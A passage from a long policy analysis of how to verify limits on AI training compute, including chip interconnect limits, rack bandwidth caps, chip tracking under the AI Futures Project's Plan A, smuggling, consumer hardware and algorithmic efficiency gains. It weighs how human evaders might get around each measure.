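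The disagreement is therefore about the limit on training. If governments raised it to 10²⁵ FLOP, they could raise the registration threshold to 160 H100s, and a single unregistered cluster would still take two years to reach the limit. Most university laboratories would then be exempt, and the clusters inspectors look for would be easier to find. But governments would give up much of the margin that MIRI wants in case algorithms improve or dangerous abilities appear sooner than expected.

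## Limiting how fast and how widely chips can connect

Manufacturers could make it harder to combine small clusters by building chips that exchange data quickly only with a few approved chips. Someone could still buy thousands of them, but would struggle to use them all on one model. The American export rules of 2022 also covered link speed, but only at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The limits proposed here range from 100 kilobytes to one gigabyte per second.

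### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set in the same 2024 paper as their chip licences. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes it, the manufacturer would group chips into a pod. Each chip could exchange data quickly with the others in its pod but only slowly with anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces one suggested limit for outside traffic, less than 1 gigabyte per second, to a consultation by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

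The chips would enforce the rule themselves by regularly testing whether anyone had changed their firmware or added a chip to the pod, and would stop working if so. The H100 already has fast links inside the server and checks its own firmware, but it does not limit traffic to the outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such limits as speculative, the lowest of its four grades of readiness.

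No single part of a cluster is well placed to check the connections between chips. The software that operators use to manage a cluster can list everything in it, but a dishonest operator could alter the software. Network cards and switches are harder to alter but detect only the devices directly connected to them. To solve this, each chip could encrypt everything it sends and only its permitted partners could have the keys, so the route the data takes wouldn't matter. The H100 has encryption circuits for its connection to the server's main processor, but would probably need more for its NVLink ports.

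Fixed sets of chips would make repairs difficult for honest owners. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and nobody has settled how to let owners replace a failed chip without also letting them add extra ones. A cloud company could not regroup its chips for each customer, and a weather simulation that needed more chips than one pod contained would run much more slowly.

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second also looks far too high to have any effect, now that Google DeepMind and the developers of Covenant-72B have trained models over slower links. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warned in 2025 that limits on connections would become less useful as distributed training improved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what speed would stop the largest training runs but still allow scientific computing.

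### Lists of permitted partners

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. Alternatively, a "governor" would have to explicitly permit each pair of chips to connect. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, but could be several parties signing jointly. This is more flexible than a fixed set, because the governor could replace a broken chip on the list or allow a laboratory it trusted to build a larger cluster.

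Short lists do not guarantee small clusters, though. If every chip may connect to seven others but the lists overlap, one chip can pass data to a second, which can pass it to a third that is not on the first chip's list, and so on through thousands of chips. The lists limit the size of a cluster only if all its members have the same list.

The FlexHEG design deals with this by making the chips agree on who belongs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, their general description of FlexHEG, suggest the following rule:

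1. By default, a chip communicates with other chips only at very low speed.
2. An owner who wants a small cluster asks a particular group of chips to form one.
3. The security processors attached to the chips confirm with each other that they all have the same list of members.
4. They add up the members' speeds and check that the total is below a limit in FLOP/s.
5. The members can then exchange data quickly, but traffic to anything outside the group stays slow.

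The limit on outside traffic could apply to the average over several days, so an owner could load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. Fast backups would be allowed if only the same cluster could decrypt them. The processors could also lift the limits for a job that a regulator had signed, such as running a model known to be safe.

In return for staying small, the cluster would be exempt from every other rule. Its owner would not have to describe the work in a form that the security processor could check, which would spare most universities and small companies a lot of trouble. Petrie and colleagues would set the maximum size low enough that even many of these clusters, joined by slow links, could not complete a dangerous training run. Rahman's simulator makes a similar calculation for small sites connected over the internet, and its results suggest that the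 maximum would have to be very low to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his proposals. That is plausible for a firmware version, but not for FlexHEG's, which needs a separate processor and a sealed enclosure.

Tamper resistance is even more important here than for licences. Escaping a licence requires unlocking every chip used, but joining separate clusters may require tampering with only the few chips that carry data between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that this could make evasion much cheaper.

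Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule assumes the parts of one AI system must exchange a lot of data. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks that each handle certain kinds of input. If the experts hardly communicate, an owner could train each one in its own small cluster, and no chip could detect that it was part of something larger. In many current models of this type, including DeepSeek's V3, the experts exchange data constantly, so only designs whose experts communicate less could avoid the rule this way. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system into smaller experts would make it perform worse.

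### Slower links between racks

Governments could limit the connections between racks in existing data centres without waiting for new chips. The aim would be to make training new models impractical while letting companies keep running finished ones, whose copies can work independently.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes per second. To run the finished model, a rack of 72 chips needs to carry only the text going in and out:

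72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.4 megabytes per second

Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as running the model. That comparison uses a very busy rack, and the average rack needs much less traffic to run the model. In 2025, Google processed roughly 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly three million H100-equivalents. If all of those chips were running models, with 100 H100-equivalents to a rack, each rack would handle about 6,200 tokens per second, or 12 to 25 kilobytes per second at two to four bytes per token.

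The mildest proposal is to replace the special cables between racks, which carry around 400 gigabytes per second, with ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes per second. Racks usually have a second network for customers' requests, which can also be very fast, so the limit would have to cover both networks. A stricter proposal is to put a simple device on each rack's connections that measures the traffic and limits it to 100 kilobytes per second.

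The table shows how these limits would affect training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with one copy in each rack. The compressed update is about 18 gigabytes, assuming the methods used for Covenant-72B would work on a model nine times larger. The last column assumes that the racks exchange compressed updates after every 20 minutes of computing, as the Covenant-72B participants did.

| Speed between racks | Time to send a full gradient | Time to send a compressed update | Time lost with compressed updates |
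|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | 3 seconds | less than 0.1 seconds | almost none |
| 100 MB/s | 3.7 hours | 3 minutes | 13% |
| 1 MB/s | 16 days | 5 hours | 94% |
| 100 KB/s | 5 months | 2 days | 99% |

Ordinary training is impractical at any of the three lower speeds. With compressed updates, a limit of 100 megabytes per second would slow training only slightly, but 1 megabyte per second would make it about 16 times slower, and 100 kilobytes per second about 150 times slower. These figures count only the time to send one update, not to receive the others, so the real delays could be longer. Racks could reduce the delays by computing for longer between exchanges, but nobody knows how rarely a model of this size can exchange updates before its quality suffers.

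The strictest limit, 100 kilobytes per second, would also interfere with running models. It is several times the average traffic but only a fourteenth of what the busy DeepSeek rack needs. Loading a model of DeepSeek's size onto a rack, at one byte per parameter, would take nearly eight days even at 1 megabyte per second, so the rules would need an exception for approved models. Companies that begin an answer on one rack and finish it on another would have to reorganise, because they move a large working record between racks. Scientific simulations that spread across many racks would be hampered about as much as AI training.

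### MIRI's test of bandwidth limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, one of the authors of MIRI's draft agreement. They rented two servers with two A100 chips each, connected by a link of 12.5 gigabytes per second. A small program on each server recorded the traffic while they ran different jobs:

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
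|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | none most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Answering text questions | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | up to about 700 KB/s |

They had worried that images and video would need too much traffic, but both stayed below 1 megabyte per second, the limit they chose. Video needed less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. Loading a model briefly exceeded the limit.

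DiLoCo was the attempt at evasion. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above any from text or images, and the alarm detected it easily.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic but not how much a limit would slow training. They write that reasonable limits would slow it prohibitively, and mention a hundredfold slowdown as an example. As a rough estimate from their totals, at 1 megabyte per second the 10 terabytes from ordinary training would take 116 days to send, and the 100 gigabytes from the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours. They did not test compression. If it worked as well as it did for Covenant-72B, it would reduce the 100 gigabytes to around one, which would take less than half an hour to send. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a limit would stop ordinary training, but not that it would stop the best methods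 for slow networks.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that network limits are "a promising approach" and want more people to work on them. They estimate that engineers would need only a couple of weeks to install simple software for monitoring and limiting traffic. The software would reveal little about a company's work, because it records how much data moves, not what the data contains. But they call their own version "trivially spoofable", since it runs on the owner's machines and the owner could make it report anything. A separate device would be harder to spoof, and they say another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to limit traffic.

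### Memory wipes, proof of work and recomputed answers

Even a perfectly enforced limit might not slow reinforcement learning much, because most of the computation goes into running the model, which the limit allows. A developer could generate the model's attempts at a task on monitored racks and adjust its parameters in a much smaller, hidden cluster with fast links. Most attempts teach the model little, so the hidden cluster would need to process only the best few per cent.

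The developer would still have to send each new version of the model back to the monitored racks. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte piece of a model would take more than eight hours to send. Developers now update models every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but training can tolerate copies that are somewhat out of date, so it might still work with a delay of hours. Developers could also keep improving their methods by training a small model in each rack and sending out only the results.

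Three additional measures could make this much harder.

**Memory wipes.** Inspectors would have the racks erase their memory every few minutes and then reload an approved model through a fast channel that accepts nothing else. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second lets through only 30 megabytes in five minutes, so the developer could never finish loading a secret 3-gigabyte model. To prove that it has erased everything, a rack would have to fill its memory with specified random data and quickly return samples from places the inspectors choose. In an early test by Amodo Design, wiping a whole rack this way seems to have taken about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, mostly because of the solid-state drives. Racks without such drives would take less time to wipe, but probably still too long.

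In a proof of work or memory, inspectors would calculate how much computation or memory the declared chatbot traffic requires and compare it with what the racks have. If the declared work accounted for more than 95 per cent of that capacity, the developer could use less than 5 per cent for anything else, which is little more than it might manage to hide in a secret data centre anyway. The calculation is difficult because chips that run language models often spend much of their time waiting for data, so a rack can look busy when it could be doing more arithmetic.

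**Recomputing outputs.** Inspectors would record what goes into and out of each rack, then rerun the declared model on a random sample to see whether it gives the same answers. Checking only one answer in a thousand would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who had faked 3,000. But rounding differences can make the same model's answers vary slightly between runs. If inspectors tolerated a 1 per cent discrepancy, a developer could hide about 1 kilobyte per second of other data in a stream of 100 kilobytes per second. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 per cent would reduce this to 10 bytes per second, or less than a megabyte a day. Recomputing would also expose customers' questions and the company's model to the machines that do the checking, so those machines would need strict limits on what they could send out.

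Any one of these measures, if it met the standard described, would probably make large training runs impractical with current methods. Developers might need a year or more to find a way around it. That estimate is uncertain because nothing in principle requires training to use so much communication. A person who trips over a shoelace learns a lesson that fits in one sentence, and better algorithms might similarly compress what a model learns. AI systems that do research could also help developers find a workaround much sooner.

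### Chips and training runs outside the limits

Limits on connections between racks don't restrict training inside a single rack. At 40 per cent efficiency, one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack would on its own reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, in a little over five months. Rack limits therefore suit a rule against the very largest training runs much better than MIRI's rule. To enforce MIRI's threshold, the limits would have to apply to smaller groups of chips, such as single servers with eight H100s.

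The right group size also changes as hardware improves. A group of 16 chips gives its owner more computing power with each new generation. A limit set in FLOP/s avoids this but covers fewer chips as chips get faster, and Aguirre expects it could eventually apply to a single chip.

Like licences, fixed sets and lists of partners would restrict only the chips that have them. Petrie and colleagues see little point in keeping exempt clusters smaller than the clusters anyone could build from unrestricted chips. Clusters can also be built from gaming cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that some customers have bought these cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

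Rack limits can cover existing chips, but only in buildings that inspectors know about. If a company with three million H100-equivalents hid 5 per cent of them, it could link those 150,000 chips at any speed. In 90 days at 40 per cent efficiency, they could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as the largest training runs of 2025. But a single cluster of that size would be easy to find, so the company would have to spread the chips over many sites and train over the slow links between them.

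## Tracking AI chips and leaving home computers alone

Limits on clusters and their connections work only for chips that inspectors know about, so some proposals begin by finding the chips. If governments can account for nearly all of them, few are left for anyone to cluster in secret. Home computers can then stay unregulated, provided they are too weak to substitute for the tracked chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed plan of this kind, called Plan A, on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It is written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and nobody builds it until 2040. The *AI 2040* site calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

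### Plan A's rules for chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, sets out the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and factories such as TSMC's, may send chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.
2. The governments find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power station produces, and the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others lead to the rest.
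3. Owners move their chips into secure "whitesites", data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect.

Buyers would have to register and would need permission to resell. Data centres that trained models would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they had declared. Eventually, either government could use cryptographic software to halt the chips at any time. Until it was ready, they would use cruder kill switches. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop.

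*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and an evader could link 20 such clusters together. Plan A has no such allowance, because every AI chip is supposed to go to an inspected building. An inspector who found 16 H100s in an office would not have to prove that they were working with chips elsewhere.

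Controlling the supply of new chips seems harder than Alexander suggests. He calls it easy because so few companies make them. Yet CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, which ought to be the easiest chipmaker to watch. Auditors from both governments would make such a scheme more difficult, but they would still have to find out who was behind each customer.

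### What the missing 1.5 per cent could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, missing 1.5 per cent. The low end of its 80 per cent range for unmonitored computing is much lower, at 0.1 per cent of the world total.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts that total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 per cent would be 300,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed and with no network losses, these chips could perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice as much as the largest training runs of 2025. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in less than two and a half hours. Even 0.1 per cent, or 20,000 chips, would reach that limit in a day and a half.

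Plan A can tolerate this because it is mostly concerned with how far a secret project is behind everyone else. The legal companies keep working under inspection, and their models keep improving. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Alexander reports the project's calculation that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage.

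One of the plan's authors estimated, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that even a well-prepared secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The author put the chance that such a project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected at around 10 per cent. The author put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent, which is a bigger problem for the plan than hidden chips if those numbers are right.

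Hidden chips would matter more if everybody else stopped developing AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a commenter suggested dismantling the whole industry that makes advanced chips. Someone replied that 100,000 hidden chips confer little advantage under Plan A but might confer a lot in a world without legal AI development. The commenter thought that espionage would probably expose such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years, with no replacements. How long chips last depends on how hard the owner runs them, but any secret project that lasts a decade would need new ones.

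### Looking for buildings and following chips

Inspectors can look for hidden data centres or trace the chips. If 300,000 hidden H100s were in one place, they would draw about 375 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips. Satellites and electricity records should reveal a site that large. If the chips were split among 100 sites, each site would draw under 4 megawatts, about as much as a factory. In groups of 16, they would need only 20 kilowatts per site, but the owner would have to run nearly 19,000 sites.

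Distributed training makes the middle option more attractive to an evader, because many ordinary-looking buildings can act as one data centre. This is the main argument for tracing chips from the factory instead of waiting to notice a building. A register can show that 3,000 chips are missing even if nobody knows where they are. But it depends on accurate first entries, and millions of chips left the factory before any register existed. A sensible verification system would trace chips and look for buildings, and would also use informants and checks on the chips themselves, so that an evader had to defeat all of these methods.

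Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two of Plan A's authors, proposes that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours and publish how much computing goes into making models more capable. It argues that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That is four times the share of chips that Plan A expects to lose altogether, so a company might find it easier to disguise work on registered chips than to hide the chips.

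### Smuggling to China

Nobody has tried to register the world's AI chips, but the United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best ones out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

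The median is 3.3 per cent of 20 million, and even the low end is about 1.5 per cent. So the number of chips that have already evaded one set of controls is probably larger than the number Plan A expects to miss. This doesn't refute the estimate, because smuggled chips are hidden from the US Commerce Department but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could find many of them if it wanted to keep an agreement. But if it wanted to cheat, it would have a large stock of chips that Nvidia's records don't list as Chinese.

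In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to trace several routes taken by restricted chips. Chinese universities acquired some, and other shipments passed through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer that handled $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. These are mostly failures to establish who the real customer is, and requiring every buyer and reseller to register by law would address them directly.

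It is sometimes easier to find out where AI chips are than how they got there. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) summarises a report that the US government believed DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and had trained its V4 model on such chips. Officials were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them.

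More recent estimates are higher. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, and newer chips would do more computing with the same power. The article appeared on 4 December 2026, after Congress had called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a hearing. Nanos and colleagues wrote that Congress was clearly concerned about chip smuggling to China and that more legislation was on the way.

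### Customer checks and location checks

American rules already include some of what Plan A would require. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists conditions that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026, when it decided to allow sales of certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities, as banks do, and show that those customers check the identities of their own customers. They must certify how well the customers guard the chips, and obtain a promise that nobody will disclose models trained on the chips without informing the US government. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker has reported.

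Alexander argues that these rules caused almost no protest, although they resemble rules that people call dystopian when they appear in Plan A. The paperwork is comparable, but the conditions are attached to permission to export, so an American company that buys chips for use in the United States does not have to meet them.

According to CSIS, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled AI chips to have built-in security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The Trump administration recommended location checks that July. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that neither the bills nor the recommendation settled how the checks would work or what they would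 cost.

One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. The check reveals only a rough location, but it doesn't require anyone to visit the chip.

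The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device near the server can then answer for the chip. The 2025 attacks on protected computing showed that owners with physical access have extracted such keys from other hardware. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The exporter would then know that it was missing and could refuse to sell to that customer again, but would not know where the chip had gone. Knowing that a chip is missing would considerably improve export enforcement, but it is not enough for Plan A, whose inspectors have to find the chip.

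### Five to ten per cent of the world's phones and computers

The plan leaves consumer hardware alone for now. Alexander reports its estimate that training one frontier model would require linking about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. He thinks the Chinese government could just conceivably recruit that many, but not secretly.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose there are six billion phones and computers, so 5 per cent is 300 million. *I can do it with a distributed heart*, a magazine article about decentralised training, puts the raw speed of one of Nvidia's most capable chips at roughly that of 300 top-end iPhones. If that chip is an H100, the 300 million devices together have the peak speed of a million H100s. They would have to average about 6.5 per cent of that speed to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If owners lent their devices for only eight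 hours a night, the devices would have to average about 20 per cent during those hours, slightly less than the Pluralis network managed with much better machines.

Several of these assumptions favour the evader. Most phones are slower than a top-end iPhone, although a gaming computer is much faster. Memory is a bigger problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, a phone with 8 gigabytes could hold at most 500 million parameters during training, so a single copy of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take more than 1,300 phones. Pluralis, by comparison, split its model into seven parts. Passing every piece of text through 1,300 phones and back over home connections would be far too slow with any method demonstrated so far.

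The estimate is therefore reasonable, and perhaps cautious, for the largest training runs, but it is much less reassuring about smaller ones. At the same average speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 600,000 devices, or 0.01 per cent of the world's total. An evader would use gaming-class machines rather than phones, and judging by the evidence from Pluralis, a few thousand to a few tens of thousands would probably be enough. So Plan A can ignore home computers only because it accepts that secret projects may train models well behind the frontier. A government that adopted MIRI's limit would have to take home computers into account.

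Home computers are currently worth little for AI training. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten looked into renting out an RTX 4070 gaming card and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity cost. But customers can now rent data-centre chips instead, and someone who could not get those legally would pay more for home computers.

### Production limits and redesigned chips

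As consumer hardware gets faster, the same training run will take a smaller share of it. If the world's consumer computing power doubled, the share would fall to between 2.5 and 5 per cent. Plan A suggests acting if production seems on track to reach about twice its current level. At today's growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, according to Alexander, although an AI-driven economic boom could bring it forward. The capacity of AI chips is growing much faster, and has roughly doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

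One proposed response is cap-and-trade, which some governments use for pollution. A government would cap the total computing power of the consumer chips that manufacturers could sell each year and issue permits for that amount. A games-console maker that needed more permits could buy them from a phone maker that needed fewer. Customers would pay higher prices but would not need a licence, which is why Alexander compares the system to a tax.

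The other response is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI models. Manufacturers could sell the redesigned chips in any quantity, and only the old designs would need permits. Alexander considers this the more likely outcome and says it would remove the need for taxes or limits.

It is also the least developed part of the plan. As one of Alexander's readers objected, AI and computer graphics both consist largely of additions and multiplications on tables of numbers, so a chip that cannot do these would be of little use. A manufacturer could make the chip slow at the multiplications AI uses most, but that would also slow the small AI models that phones and games increasingly rely on. It could instead design the chip to detect and block AI training. Nvidia tried this approach with cryptocurrency mining and soon lost control of the restriction.

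Limiting memory looks more promising, because training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and running a finished model takes two or fewer. A machine with 16 gigabytes could run a model with up to 8 billion parameters at two bytes each but train one with only a billion. People could still split a model across machines, but they would need more machines and have to send more data between them. The limit would also inconvenience video editors and anyone else who needs a lot of memory.

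### Controlled substances and home servers

Alexander's best argument is that governments already regulate products this way without controlling everyone's life. American factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy them, must register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. The rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but people who do not make, sell or take these drugs hardly notice the rules. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

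Alexander expects Plan A to raise chip prices by a few per cent and to move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation to about the 95th. These figures are guesses. His own guess for the regulatory burden was lower, from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison works for Nvidia and Google but less well for people who run their own servers. One reader built a home computer in 2016 from old data-centre parts, which were much cheaper than equally powerful new ones, and feared having to register such a machine in future. If every AI chip has to stay in an inspected data centre, home users won't be able to buy those chips second-hand. The same reader strongly opposed any lock that restricted what owners could do with their computers, and Alexander's redesigned consumer chip might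 well be such a lock.

Other readers doubted that a law could separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Supporters replied that the specialised chips are easy to identify from their specifications, and that regulators often draw arbitrary lines. American food inspectors, for example, object to apple butter if it averages four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams. A stronger version of the objection is that manufacturers would design chips just below the line, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20, evaders would buy them, and the regulator would lower the line. Each step would be reasonable, but after enough of them the rules would cover a good home computer.

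Some legislators want to stop this in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, requires any state or local restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That test is demanding, but a state that believed an AI might kill its citizens would have a strong case for meeting it. The Act also could not block Plan A, because a valid federal law overrides a state one.

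### Who could read what people ask an AI

The most serious objection on grounds of liberty concerns data centres rather than home computers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, points out that inspectors would connect monitoring equipment to the data centres where nearly all AI models run, and could read the traffic in plain text. Plan A expects people to use AI for business, engineering and politics, so a government with access to that traffic could learn nearly everything about its citizens. The review compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

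The plan includes a promise that AI companies will not store consumers' conversations. By the reviewer's account, full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic form would cover another 100 million. Up to 100 billion could operate with neither, about a thousand times the other two groups combined.

People could not easily evade the controls by running a model at home either, because from 2030 the plan would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody would search home computers for older models, but these would fall further behind each year, and their owners would have to use the monitored data centres for anything better.

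One of the plan's authors answered that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The author added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use. This is a substantial concession because it suggests that governments could keep track of the chips without reading most of what the chips process. The reviewer would presumably repeat the review's point that the privacy rules can be separated from the rest of the plan, and that nothing in the agreement would stop either government from dropping them.

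## How better algorithms wear down a fixed hardware limit

A limit set in FLOP would weaken every year even if governments tracked every AI chip, nobody broke a lock, and home computers never got faster. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, by improving the design of the models, the training text and the methods for adjusting the parameters. A cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model today may therefore be large enough in a few years.

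### How fast the need for computation falls

Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computation it takes to reach the same score on the same test. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a little under a threefold reduction each year. That figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

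A more recent estimate, which also reflects later stages such as reinforcement learning, is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then used this equation:

ability = k × log(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much a developer gains by using more computation with the same methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family at several sizes with one set of methods. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

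The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of four and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI got higher figures by measuring how quickly other developers catch up. For each level of ability, Scher found the model that reached it with the least computation, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

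Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how better algorithms can wear down a fixed hardware limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the computation to train that Qwen2.5-72B did, yet it performed better than the older model, which was released seven and a half months earlier. However, the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

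A critic of Scher's post objected that the results for individual levels of ability ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Newer models are also more likely to have had training aimed at the tests. The critic still expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year on Scher's measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists one much lower estimate of threefold a year and another of fourfold, which was a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

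Catching up is faster than leading partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The rate a regulator should use therefore depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If an evader can learn from one, Scher's figure is more relevant. If the limit has stopped everyone from building one, the evader has no such model to learn from, and sixfold is probably a better guess.

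### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. The largest training runs of 2025 used five times 10²⁶ FLOP. Under President Biden's revoked order, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without reporting them.

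backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Plan A is an example. It would make new training methods public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. But the plan also expects to miss about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and at 40 per cent of their peak speed those could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days.

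Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more. If, as Nesov guesses, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods introduced since are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That total presumably leaves out the experiments Anthropic ran to develop its methods, which a secret project might have to repeat.

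The disclosure is a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's draft agreement. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is still a hundred times lower, but that margin will shrink.

### A three-year example

If progress continues at a steady rate, then:

computation needed later = computation needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^(number of years)

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take about 5 × 10²¹ in three years. That is below 10²² FLOP, the threshold under which MIRI's agreement requires no report or approval. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to train such a model now, but could then do it in a little over a week.

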